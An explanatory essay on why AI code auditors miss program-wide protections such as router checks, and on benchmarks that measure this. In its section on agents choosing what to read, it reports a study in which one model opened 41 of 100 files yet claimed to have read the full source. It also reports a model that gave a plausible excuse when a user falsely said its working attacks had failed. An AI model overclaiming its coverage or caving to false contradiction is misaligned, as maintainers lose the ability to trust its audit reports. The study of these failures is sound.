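# Why AI code auditors miss program-wide protections and overstate severity

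## What a code auditor has to establish

Code auditing is the examination of a program's source code for flaws an attacker could exploit. Human specialists do it, scanning tools do part of it, and large language models now do a growing share. An AI auditor is a language model, alone or inside a larger system, that reads code and reports security flaws. Each report that a particular piece of code is vulnerable is a finding. The software's maintainers, who receive and judge findings, repeatedly complain that many findings from AI auditors describe a danger that another part of the program already prevents, and that many of the real ones have exaggerated severity ratings.

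A small web application that stores invoices shows how the first mistake comes about.

```python
# invoices.py
def export_invoice(id):
    invoice = db.find("invoices", id)
    return to_csv(invoice)

# routes.py
router.use("/admin", require_admin)
router.get("/admin/invoices/:id/export", export_invoice)
```

The function takes an invoice number, loads that invoice from the database and returns it as a file. It doesn't check who made the request. Anyone who reads only `invoices.py` will conclude that a stranger can download every customer's invoices by trying each invoice number in turn. That would be broken access control, ranked first in the 2025 OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web security risks (eSecurity Planet, *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*).

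The conclusion is wrong because of one line in the other file. The router, which matches each incoming web address to the function that handles it, runs `require_admin` before any handler whose address begins with `/admin`. Only administrators can reach those handlers, and they are allowed to see all the invoices.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. An auditor who reports one has to establish that an attacker can reach the flawed code, that the attacker controls the input that triggers the flaw, that exploiting it gives the attacker something they were not already allowed, and that no protection blocks the attack. In the invoice application, an outsider can choose any `id` but cannot reach the function, and an administrator who can reach it gains nothing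 by exploiting the flaw.

The condition that reporters most easily forget is gain, meaning that an exploit must give the attacker an ability they did not already have. Empirical Security's *The Vulnerability Identity Crisis* discusses an integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too big for its allotted space, in a program that the attacker has to start from the command line. Exploiting it only lets the attacker run something at the command line, yet security professionals disagree about whether such a flaw is a vulnerability or just a bug. The Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model* settles many such cases in advance. It excludes actions by users who already hold the privileges for them, and anything the all-powerful root user does on the main system. It classes a bug as only a weakness if the bug permits one violation only after another has succeeded.

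The maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks, reason the same way about attacks that depend on tricking someone into running a strange command. An attacker who can do that could just as well have the victim run a command that wipes the disk. *not a security issue* (2026), an essay on AI-assisted scans of curl, describes a scanner that found a function that processes a chain of form fields recursively, with no limit on depth. The scanner built a 150,000-line configuration file, ran curl on it and caused a stack overflow, a crash from exhausting the memory reserved for nested function calls. The bug was real and reproducible, but an attack would need control of the victim's configuration or command line, so the scanner, which had read curl's published disclosure policy, filed the crash as a quality bug.

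AI scanners constantly flag mismatches between documentation and behaviour, and the same essay distinguishes two kinds. A function that throws an error when it is documented to return an empty value has an ordinary bug. But if a function fails to neutralise HTML as documented, that is a vulnerability, because other code relies on it for safety.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *security bugs* guide, most reports to the kernel's security team concern regular bugs and come from people who did not know the threat model, the project's account of which attackers it defends against. In *Documentation*, a proposed change to that guide, Tarreau (2026) linked a rise in such reports to automated tools.

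### Following data from source to sink

For a large class of vulnerabilities, auditors use three terms to describe the route from attacker to harm. A source is a point where untrusted data enters the program, such as a form field or a web address. A sink is an operation that becomes dangerous when untrusted data reaches it, such as a database query. A sanitizer is a step between them that checks or transforms the data so that the sink can use it safely. Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, has a *taint mode* that reports a finding when data from a source reaches a sink without passing through a sanitizer.

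How far the search extends matters a good deal. *About data flow analysis*, in the documentation for GitHub's CodeQL analysis tool, distinguishes local data flow, which stays inside one function, from global data flow, which crosses between functions and through stored objects. Local analysis is fast and often precise. Global analysis takes more time and computing power, so query writers have to limit their queries to particular sources and sinks. Real flows can be long. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, from Google, describes values that enter through a web frontend, pass through several services, are stored in a database and much later reach a dangerous operation. According to the book, a person usually can't review all such flows in a large application, even with tools.

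In the invoice application, the source is the `id` in the web address and the sink is the database lookup. `require_admin` decides whether the request goes ahead but doesn't change the `id`, so it isn't a sanitizer. An auditor who follows only the data therefore sees an open path from the internet to the invoices. To judge the function correctly, the auditor has to know a rule about the whole program.

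### Rules that hold across a whole program

Google defines a system invariant as a property that is always true, no matter how the system's environment behaves or misbehaves. A cross-cutting invariant is one that holds across a program but is enforced outside the code it protects. The mechanism that enforces it is a global protection. In the invoice example, the invariant is that only administrators reach code under `/admin`, and the global protection is the router's `require_admin` line.

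Besides routers, a function's callers may enforce a protection. *Safe Coding*, a technical report from Google (Kern, 2025), gives the example of `getWidgetsBy(criterion)`, which pastes its argument straight into a SQL database query. The function is harmless as long as every caller passes trusted text. If even one caller passes text from a stranger, the stranger can rewrite the query, an attack known as SQL injection. To tell whether the function is safe, an auditor has to inspect every place in the program that calls it, and sometimes the callers of those callers.

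Types can do the same job with less reading. Kern's remedy is a string type, `TrustedSqlString`, which programmers can build only from text in the program's own source code. The query function accepts only this type, so code that passes it a plain string fails to compile. An auditor who knows the type's definition can stop worrying about the queries, but seeing only a query function and a variable isn't enough to justify that.

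Framework defaults are even less visible, because the application's own code may not mention them. Django, a framework for building websites in Python, limits request bodies to 2.5 megabytes unless a developer changes the setting, so its security team rejects any demonstration of an attack that needs a bigger request. Build configuration can also leave dangerous code out of the program. For example, curl's maintainers do not treat a flaw as a security problem if it exists only in debug mode, or only in features that are off by default and labeled "experimental" in the documentation.

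Other protections are part of the deployment rather than the source code. Some Django features read a user's identity from a request header and rely on a web server in front of the application to remove any forged copy. An auditor with the application's complete source code may still be unable to tell whether that server exists or removes forged headers.

Finally, some code has a documented contract that requires callers to do something before they use it. Django, for example, offers functions that run raw SQL, and its documentation makes developers responsible for sanitizing whatever they put in. *What is a Security Bug?* (2026), a developer's essay, similarly argues that when a program passes a library a null pointer where the library forbids one, the calling developer is at fault and the library has no vulnerability, though the application that made the call might. Such a contract makes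 the caller responsible for the protection but doesn't ensure that the caller provides it, so the same line of code can deserve different verdicts in an audit of the library and in an audit of a program that uses it.

Engineers like to enforce rules in one place because if every function had to check permissions itself, somebody would eventually forget. Google's preferred design puts authentication, authorization and logging into a shared framework that applies them to every method of a service. Developers then cannot omit the checks, and a security reviewer can understand the access rules from the framework and its configuration without reading each method. Kern reports that hundreds of Google web applications built on such frameworks have together averaged less than one report a year of cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a hostile script in a page that other people view. Hundreds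 of applications that use the protected database interfaces have had no reported SQL injection for more than a decade.

One line in a router can protect thousands of functions that have no check of their own and don't need one. This saves engineers work, but an auditor who misses the line will wrongly judge every function it covers to be unprotected.

### Two opposite errors

Where the rule holds, ignorance of it produces a false positive, or false alarm: a finding that describes no real vulnerability. The report on `export_invoice` is one. Where the rule is broken somewhere else, the same ignorance hides a real flaw. Suppose a developer adds a line to `routes.py` so that a new reports page can use the same function:

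```python
router.get("/reports/invoices/:id", export_invoice)
```

This address does not begin with `/admin`, so `require_admin` never runs and anyone can export the invoices. The code of `export_invoice` has not changed, so an auditor who noted earlier that only administrators can export invoices, and who never rereads the routes, will miss the vulnerability.

The protection itself can also fail. In February 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-2880* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, described a flaw in `@fastify/middie`, a package that lets developers attach a check to part of a site, much as the invoice application does. Under certain router settings, such as one that ignores doubled slashes, an attacker could write an address that skipped the check and still reached the handler behind it. A second flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14198* (2026), followed in July.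 The package decoded an encoded slash in an address before deciding whether the check applied, but the router left the slash encoded when choosing the handler. If the check covered a path with a variable part, such as an invoice number, an attacker could get past it by putting an encoded slash in that part. Both flaws scored 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's common severity scale, and an auditor who read only the handlers would have seen neither.

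Next.js, a framework for web applications, has had similar trouble. *CVE-2025-29927 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records that attackers could bypass authorization checks in middleware, the code that runs before a request reaches its page. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-44574*, on a later bypass in Next.js, gives the workaround of enforcing authorization in the page or route as well. An auditor could therefore reasonably recommend a second check inside `export_invoice`, in case the router's check fails. But reporting the function as unprotected while the router's check works is still a false alarm.

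### Counting the errors

Three measures summarise how often an auditor is right. Precision is the share of findings that are real, and the false discovery rate is one minus precision. Recall is the share of the program's real vulnerabilities that the auditor finds. The invented figures below describe three auditors of a larger version of the invoice application, which has 20 real vulnerabilities.

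| Auditor's method | Findings | Real | False | Missed | Precision | False discovery rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each function alone | 50 | 15 | 35 | 5 | 30% | 70% | 75% |
| Also reads the routes correctly | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 60% | 40% | 75% |
| Dismisses every finding on an `/admin` handler | 22 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 55% | 45% | 60% |

Reading the routes removes 25 false alarms about handlers that the router protects, which doubles precision without lowering recall. The third auditor knows the rule but applies it without checking for exceptions. Three of the handlers have a second, unguarded address, like the one for the reports page, so this auditor dismisses three real flaws along with the false alarms. Its precision is far higher than that of the auditor who reads each function in isolation, but it finds fewer of the flaws.

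Recall is hard to measure in a real program because nobody has a complete list of its vulnerabilities. Researchers usually estimate it from known flaws. Measuring precision only requires someone to judge each finding, but the result depends on what the judge accepts as real. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, publishes a "true positive rate" for the vulnerabilities that Claude finds in open-source software. Statisticians ordinarily use that phrase for recall, but Anthropic uses it for precision, the share of findings reviewed by outside security firms that the firms confirmed. The figure includes duplicates and findings that maintainers decline to fix, so a stricter judge could arrive at a lower number from the same findings.

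### From single functions to whole repositories

Much of the research on language models as auditors began by giving a model one function and asking whether it was vulnerable. That question can't be answered for `export_invoice` from the function alone, because all the code that determines the answer is in another file. Some later methods supplied the function together with a fixed selection of surrounding code. *DREA* (2026) contrasts that approach with a more active one that uses an agent (a model that can use tools and choose its next step). The agent forms a suspicion, then searches the repository (the project's full collection of files) for evidence to support or refute it. *VulnGym* (2026) describes such agents as tracing paths from a program's entry points to its unsafe operations.

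Studies of single functions and studies of whole projects measure different things. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compares only tools that can scan a complete repository, and leaves out several well-known methods because their evaluations dealt mainly with single functions. A model's score for sorting preselected functions into safe and vulnerable gives little idea of how many false alarms it would raise when run on an entire project.

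A model can also reach a correct verdict without understanding the code. It might call `export_invoice` safe because its database call looks tidy, and be right by accident. *DREA* tests for this by scoring whether the model's stated reason matches the documented cause of the flaw. It uses 100 pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python code, each linked to its full repository.

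## The view that auditors are shown too little of the program

The most charitable explanation of a false alarm is that the auditor never received the code that would have prevented it. Early language models could read only short texts, and long inputs still cost more, so tools have often split programs into pieces before giving them to a model. If a tool splits the invoice application into functions, the model receives the three lines of `export_invoice` without the router's `require_admin` line, which is in a different piece. The model must then answer only yes or no to whether the function is vulnerable.

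Neither answer is justified, because the function's text is the same in the original application, where it is safe, and in the version with the extra `/reports` address, where it isn't. Suppose that 100 programs contain exactly this function, and that 90 protect it in the router while 10 leave it open. A model that always answers "vulnerable" catches all 10 flaws but raises 90 false alarms, a precision of 10%, while one that always answers "safe" raises no false alarms but misses every flaw. Better reasoning about the function won't help, because nothing in it distinguishes the 10 programs from the 90. The correct answer is "cannot tell" or, more usefully, "vulnerable if anyone but an administrator can reach it".

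On this view, the errors come from the harness, the software that feeds the model code, gives it tools and filters its findings. Showing the model more of the program would then fix them.

### Benchmarks built from single functions

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection published in leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a given function contained a security flaw.

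To find out how often a function's own code is enough to tell whether it is vulnerable, they drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers independently studied each function alongside the change meant to fix it, which took more than 150 hours. They first judged whether each function really was the source of a vulnerability, and only 151 of the 300 were. The datasets' makers had labelled every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, including functions that a developer had only tidied up or adapted to a change elsewhere.

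The researchers then found that a reader could not identify the flaw in any of the 151 functions from that function alone. One function, from Google's TensorFlow Lite, divides by an argument called `num_splits`. It crashes if a caller passes zero, but every caller might already rule that out. Most of the missing information concerned a function's arguments or the behaviour of other functions it called.

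They also ran the test in reverse on 90 functions labelled secure. For 82 of these, they could invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

This is strong evidence that a function alone is rarely enough to prove a vulnerability, but the function can still be a useful clue. Division by an unchecked argument is more suspicious than division by a constant, and an auditor can reasonably use that difference to decide where to look next. The sample was also mainly C code with many memory errors, so it provides little direct evidence about missing permission checks.

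Models' high scores on some datasets don't show that the functions contain enough information to find flaws. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, discarding the order and structure of the code, and compared it with the best published methods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The word counter scored 0.86 on BigVul, where the best method scored 0.96, and 0.62 on Devign, against 0.68. On DiverseVul it scored only 0.11, against 0.48. On at least two of the datasets, a model can therefore score well by using patterns of vocabulary that have nothing to do with finding flaws.

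One possible fix is to let the model abstain, but an auditor that sees only single functions would then have almost nothing to report. Risse and colleagues also suggest asking the model to write a program in which the function would be vulnerable, so that someone can compare this invented context with the real one. For `export_invoice`, the model would write a route without `require_admin`, and someone would then check whether `routes.py` contains such a route.

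### Adding the neighbouring code

A more obvious remedy is to include the target's callees (the functions it calls) and callers (the functions that call it), but this doesn't help in the invoice application. The callees, `db.find` and `to_csv`, have nothing to do with permissions. No function calls `export_invoice` by name, because the router stores a reference to it and runs it when a matching request arrives.

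*Antaeus* (2026), which describes a system for finding logic flaws, reaches the same conclusion about access-control flaws and leaks of sensitive information. Such flaws depend on facts about the whole repository that a model can't reliably recover from one function, even with its direct callees. The system therefore begins by having an agent examine the complete repository and describe the program's purpose, users, resources and exposed interfaces. It includes that description with every later question about a single function.

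Experiments that simply add callers and callees have had discouraging results. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two small, older code models on three datasets, with and without the surrounding functions and global variables. Adding this context lowered accuracy slightly in all six comparisons. One model, UniXcoder, fell from 56.7% to 54.2% on the PrimeVul dataset, though both scores are close to chance.

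The same researchers then had a language model summarise each piece of context and rank it by relevance. They trained a model on worked examples of reasoning that used the selected pieces, and accuracy on PrimeVul rose to 67.8%. Without this training, selecting the context did not help strong code models.

Results for newer models were mixed. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on vulnerable functions written in C, C++ and Python. GPT-4.1 Mini recognised 74% of one set of functions as vulnerable when given the functions alone, but only 54% when also given their callees. Adding callers lowered GPT-5 Mini's rate from 88% to 77%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recognised at least 95% overall in every condition.

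Every function in this test was vulnerable, so a model that answered "vulnerable" every time would have scored 100%. The test therefore does not establish that context does harm. The extra code may have made GPT-4.1 Mini worse at spotting flaws, or more likely to treat them as prevented by some other function. The second change could reduce false alarms in a real audit, but the experiment could not detect this because it included no safe functions.

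### Long files

By 2024, many models had a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at one time) large enough to hold entire source files. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) tested whether models could use that room to find three kinds of flaws: cross-site scripting, SQL injection, and path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening files outside the intended folder. The six models tested, all now old, included GPT-4o and Llama 3.

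In 794 real files with known flaws, the models were less likely to find a flaw if the file was long or the flaw came late in it. Real files differ in many other ways, so the researchers also built artificial ones. They took five flaws of each kind and put each into a block of roughly 500 characters. They moved each block in steps of 500 characters through files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters, filling the rest with other code from the flaw's original file or repository.

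Detection fell as the files grew, and fell more steeply as the flaw moved towards the end. In the longest files the models concentrated on the beginning, and the wrong locations they gave were usually within the first 6,000 characters. Yet 25,000 characters is only about 5% of what GPT-4o could accept. It often missed vulnerable lines that were well within its context window.

Cutting the files into smaller pieces helped the models find more flaws. With the best piece size for each model and kind of flaw, recall was on average 37% higher than with whole files. GPT-3.5's recall on cross-site scripting doubled, from 19% to 38%. But precision fell, and most of the new false alarms came from lost context. For example, all six models flagged a database query containing a variable called `user_input` because the code that sanitised the variable was in another piece.

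Here, splitting the code into smaller pieces to remedy inattention causes the same mistake as the one about `export_invoice`. The exact lengths at which these six models struggled are a poor guide to current models, but the trade-off is more lasting because smaller pieces will separate more code from its protections whichever model reads them.

### Flaws that lie between two pieces of code

Missing context also hides real vulnerabilities. At the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, Konstantinov and Iarlykanova's *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark* presented 33 examples of what they call confusion vulnerabilities, written in Python with the web framework Flask. In these examples, different parts of a program interpret what they are handling differently, so one part may check a value while another acts on a different one.

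In one of them, an online shop has middleware that rejects negative tips. The middleware reads the tip with a helper function that checks the web address first and then the body of the request, but the function that charges the customer checks the body first. An attacker puts a tip of 20 in the address and a tip of −50 in the body. The middleware approves the 20, the charging function applies the −50, and the shop gives the attacker $50.

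An auditor who sees only the charging function might wrongly report that nothing checks the tip, though the function is exploitable. An auditor who knows only that middleware rejects negative tips will dismiss the finding. To understand the flaw, an auditor needs to see the middleware, the helper and the charging function together and notice the order in which each looks for the value.

In another example, a permission check and a database update both fetch a restaurant's number through the same helper, which removes each number from the request as it reads it. If an attacker whose own restaurant is number 2 sends a list containing 2 and then 1, the check reads 2 and passes, and the update then reads 1 and changes that restaurant's menu.

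Konstantinov and Iarlykanova report that static analysers, which examine code without running it, detected none of the 33 examples with their built-in rules. Their slides don't name the analysers, but some of the custom rules they propose are in Semgrep and CodeQL formats. The result applies to conventional scanners, so it doesn't show how many of these flaws an AI auditor would find. The presenters think language models can often follow such flows across several files, but they warn that results depend on the prompt, vary from run to run and become expensive in large repositories.

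A flaw in Little CMS, a widely used colour-management library, shows how an incomplete check can make code look secure. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a 2026 blog post, explains that the library checks whether an image's pixel format matches the expected colour model. A match normally means that both have the same number of colour channels. However, a wildcard value passes the check without any comparison, so a crafted file can claim 13 channels where the library expects one. Later, code in a different source file reads past the end of the memory set aside for a pixel. According to the post, an agent that reads the check finds it plausible and judges the code secure. The agent would need to see both files to find the flaw, and would still have to connect them.

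### When the model chooses what to read

Many current auditors are agents that can open any file in the repository, so what they see depends partly on their own search. An agent that starts in `invoices.py` has to search for other mentions of `export_invoice`, open `routes.py` and notice the line above the route. If it stops early, it raises the same false alarm as a model that was given only one function.

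Agents often stop before they have looked at every file. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models up to five review tasks each, with 20 runs per task. One task was a security audit of a billing service with 100 short files, which together would have filled less than 4% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models. Across all the tasks, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, even though a file counted as read if the agent saw a single line unique to it. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files, declared that it had read the full source and missed all four flaws that the researchers had planted.

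Agents reported a planted flaw 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Runs in which agents read more code might have been better in other ways too, but a controlled experiment with six of the models also suggests that reading more helps. The researchers either forbade the agents to delegate or required them to hand parts of the review to subagents, additional agents that work under the first one. With delegation, the average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted flaws reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Some of the increase in flaws reported may have come from giving each subagent a smaller job.

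These figures cover missed flaws. An agent that fails to open a flawed file will presumably also fail to open some routers and configuration files, but Smyth and colleagues didn't measure how many false alarms this causes.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) came closer to measuring that. The study used DeepSec, an open-source harness, to audit about 150 files of a real program that gives applications access to language models. Four models worked as agents, first with a minimal prompt and then with a detailed one that included advice on avoiding false alarms. Six further conditions added information about the repository to the detailed prompt. The main condition supplied a CodeQL map showing which functions call each other, where requests enter, where attacker-controlled data appears and which guards stand in the way.

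Each model rechecked its own findings and discarded those that failed the recheck. A model from a different family then reviewed the rest, and the researchers tried to confirm them with working demonstrations. The table gives the share of remaining security findings that this review rejected or could not confirm, with the average number of confirmed findings per run in brackets.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and CodeQL map |
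|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.0% (80.0) | 6.5% (86.5) | 5.3% (80.0) |
| Composer-2.5 | 18.4% (72.5) | 11.2% (91.5) | 18.3% (87.0) |
| GLM-5.1 | 13.3% (30.5) | 28.4% (71.5) | 29.4% (42.0) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 32.3% (13.0) | 20.8% (21.0) | 32.9% (25.5) |

Galea Curmi and Wilde mainly compare the first and last columns. Between them, the false-report rate roughly halved for GPT-5.5, barely changed for Composer and Gemma, and more than doubled for GLM. But those columns differ in both the prompt and the supplied context. The last two columns are a better test of the context itself, and there the rate fell by about one percentage point for GPT-5.5 and rose for the other three models. If missing context were the main cause of false reports, the map should have reduced them much more.

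The numbers are noisy, however, because each condition had only two runs and a model's count of confirmed findings could change by a third between them. In another condition, agents received a small part of a similar map and a tool for looking up the rest. Gemma used the tool in only 3 of 32 batches of files in each run, yet its false-report rate was 15.8%, its lowest in any condition. GPT-5.5 used the tool in every batch, and its rate was 8.1%, slightly higher than with the detailed prompt alone.

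A map of a repository can't include protections that exist only in the deployment. Galea Curmi and Wilde acknowledge that maintainers may rely on such protections, so some findings that passed the review could still be false alarms to the people who run the software. They also think models exaggerate severity when they can't see every control that limits the damage, but the experiment didn't test this.

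Under the detailed prompt, the agent must check for middleware but count only middleware that wraps the handler directly. The prompt treats middleware that runs earlier, at the front of the system, as insufficient on its own, because developers can misconfigure it and some routes may escape it. The bypasses in Next.js and `@fastify/middie` show that this caution has some basis. Still, an agent following the instruction could report `export_invoice` even after opening `routes.py` and reading the `require_admin` line.

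## The view that auditors misjudge protections they can see

If an auditor reports `export_invoice` after reading the router's check, showing it more of the program won't help, because it has drawn the wrong conclusion from code it already has.

There are several proposed explanations. The function looks like a textbook example of broken access control, and the auditor may give that resemblance more weight than the router's check. It may notice the check but consider it too weak. It may assume that a request can reach the function through an address outside `/admin`, though no such address exists. Or it may report the function because it was told to find vulnerabilities and this was the most suspicious code it found.

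Controlled experiments show that changing a prompt's wording changes auditors' verdicts. The evidence for the other explanations is weaker because it comes from individual cases and from tests in which missing context could also explain the results.

### Discounting a real guard

Checkmarx's *Unearned Confidence* describes a case from OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system. An old vulnerability, CVE-2022-4506, had let users upload files of any type. A Checkmarx researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether the developers' fix was sufficient, and the model confidently answered that it wasn't.

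Before the fix, OpenEMR trusted the file type that the uploader declared. The new code determines the type on the server and skips any file whose type it cannot determine. A function called `isWhiteFile` then rejects any file whose type is not on a list of permitted types. Claude objected that the new code determines the type without acting on it, and that `isWhiteFile` runs only when the `secure_upload` setting is on. But that setting is on by default, so a standard installation enforces the list.

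Checkmarx concludes that the model treated the whitelist as incidental and a default protection as optional. The first criticism is harder to support than the second, because Claude called `isWhiteFile` "the real guard". Missing context may also have contributed, since the default is defined in a different file and the researcher later had to tell the model to read all the relevant files. Claude eventually corrected itself, but the researcher had also pointed out the whitelist function and the default setting, so it is unclear whether further reading alone would have been enough. Checkmarx sells security tools, and this is one case with one model.

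In the same researcher's next test, Claude called OpenEMR's fix for a cross-site scripting flaw "trivially bypassable" and suggested two attacks, one of which worked. When the researcher falsely said that neither had worked, Claude gave a plausible technical reason for the failure. Claude had been right to doubt the fix, but it gave way when a user contradicted it without evidence.

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort of the security vendor AISLE, gives a clearer example of arguing a guard away. The test used a function from the FreeBSD operating system that copied network data into a fixed-size buffer and could write past its end. Six models examined the vulnerable version and the repaired version three times each. All six found the flaw in the vulnerable version every time. On the repaired version, GPT-OSS-120b was right every time and Qwen3 32B twice, while the other four models raised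 false alarms in 11 of their 12 runs.

Models that rejected the repair invented bypasses that would work only if the data's length were a signed number, one that can be negative. In FreeBSD the length is unsigned, so these attacks are impossible. The length is declared in a separate header file, so the error is partly due to missing context. Still, a careful auditor who didn't know the type would have looked it up or reported the uncertainty.

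### Following a path that cannot occur

Another of Fort's tests avoids the problem of missing context by using a short Java program that contains everything a reader needs. The program puts the word "safe", the visitor's input and the word "moresafe" in a list, in that order. It removes the first item, then inserts the item at position 1 into a database query. Java counts positions from zero, so position 1 now holds "moresafe" and the visitor's input never reaches the query. The code looks vulnerable to SQL injection, and a small change could make it so, but it isn't vulnerable as written.

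Fort gave the snippet to more than 25 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that position 1 held the visitor's input. Every Claude model up to Opus 4.5 failed, as did every GPT-4.1 model and every GPT-5.4 model except the Pro version. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly, and so did some much smaller models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traced the list correctly but still began its answer by reporting a critical SQL injection. A failure to follow the data does not easily explain that answer, which suggests that the code's appearance separately influenced the verdict.

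*VulnAgent-R2* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents, gives a rough idea of how often this happens in real audits. Two people sorted 260 of the system's errors by cause and attributed 19.2% to misjudging whether a path through the program could occur. Another 21.9% involved the unstated behaviour of helper functions.

### Comparing vulnerable code with its repair

A paired test checks whether a model's verdict depends on the protection. Researchers ask the model separately whether a function with a known vulnerability is safe and whether the same function is safe after the fix. The two versions may differ by only a few lines. The model passes if it calls the original vulnerable and the repaired version safe. If it calls both vulnerable, the repair was in the code it was given but did not change its verdict. For the invoice application, the pair would be two copies of the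 whole program, one of them without the `require_admin` line.

Guessing also gets some pairs right. Suppose a model ignores the code and answers "vulnerable" with probability *p* each time. It will flag both versions with probability *p*², clear both with probability (1 − *p*)², get the pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and get it exactly backwards with the same probability, *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.5, it gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) therefore subtracts the reversed pairs from the correct ones, which gives any model that guesses this way an expected net score of zero.

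Ordinary scores can hide the problem. A model that flags every function as vulnerable gets no pairs right, yet its precision is 50% and its recall 100%, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. Across 42 combinations of models and benchmarks, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that F1 closely tracked how often a model flagged both versions of a function and had almost no relation to how many pairs the model got right.

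Two benchmarks from 2024, PrimeVul and SecLLMHolmes, established this kind of test for language models. GPT-4 got 12.94% of the pairs in PrimeVul right when prompted to reason step by step. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* introduced SecLLMHolmes, which used a small, hand-picked set of real and artificial programs.

Cichoń and Dmitruk repeated both tests in 2026 with seven newer models. They used 200 PrimeVul pairs, 33 from SecLLMHolmes, and 1,000 from a larger pool that included more PrimeVul data. They asked about each function three times and took the majority answer. The last four columns show the results for the larger pool.

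| Model | PrimeVul, right | SecLLMHolmes, right | Pool, right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 15% | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 6% | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 18% | 9% | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 12% | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 12% | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
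| Qwen3-Coder | 7% | 9% | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 24% | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 called 55.2% of the repaired functions vulnerable, and GPT-5.2 called 83.8% of them vulnerable. These figures are the sums of the "both flagged" and "reversed" columns. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got more pairs right than Opus 4.8, but it reversed far more, and its net score was lower.

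Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 open models on the larger pool. Of the 68 models tested in total, 64 gave the same answer for both versions of a function more often than independent guesses would. The verdicts therefore depended heavily on the text the two versions share, and the repair often did not change them. One would expect this if models judge code by its resemblance to vulnerable code.

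Missing context could produce the same result. The findings of Risse and colleagues suggest that a model that sees only one function may have reason to suspect both versions. A flag on repaired code also isn't always a false alarm. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) checked 240 alarms on repaired files and found that a quarter described other, genuine bugs. The most common cause of the rest was an overlooked check or sanitizer.

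Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads code. In six small models, the classifier rated the vulnerable version as more suspicious than its repair in 81–82% of pairs. The models' written verdicts did so in only 50–57%, where guessing gives 50%. These models' internal numbers therefore reflected some difference between the versions that was mostly missing from their verdicts.

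However, they may not have registered safety. Most repairs add code, and the classifier seems to have relied on that. Across 67 models, its median success was 55% on pairs whose repair had removed code. It may have learned to recognize what a patch usually looks like rather than whether the patch works.

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) tested the role of surface patterns more directly, in models fine-tuned on vulnerability datasets. Models trained only on labels did well on familiar kinds of examples but flagged patched functions that shared the vulnerable version's general pattern. Models also trained on written reasoning were much more stable. This is good evidence that the first group relied on pattern matching, but it doesn't show that general-purpose models make mistakes for the same reason.

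Models do even worse when their explanations are graded too. *Beyond True or False* (2026) examined the explanations of ten models, including Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fewer than 30% of responses contained correct reasoning about both the vulnerable and the patched version of the same code.

### Prompts that change the verdict

Some models strongly favour one answer whatever the code. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, tested eight models on 417 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code samples from the Linux kernel. On the vulnerabilities from before 2025, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 recognised 96.1% of the vulnerable samples but only 4.5% of the repaired ones, while GPT-4.1 mini recognised 5.7% of the vulnerable samples and 93.6% of the repaired ones. Both models showed the same bias on vulnerabilities from 2025, which were too recent for most of the eight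 models to have seen in training.

Extra context barely changed these models' accuracy. On the older vulnerabilities, accuracy averaged 44.0% when the sample was a single function and 46.2% when it included several functions or files. Naming the type of flaw to look for lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on average. The models were small or old, but the result is some evidence against the view that auditors only need to see more code.

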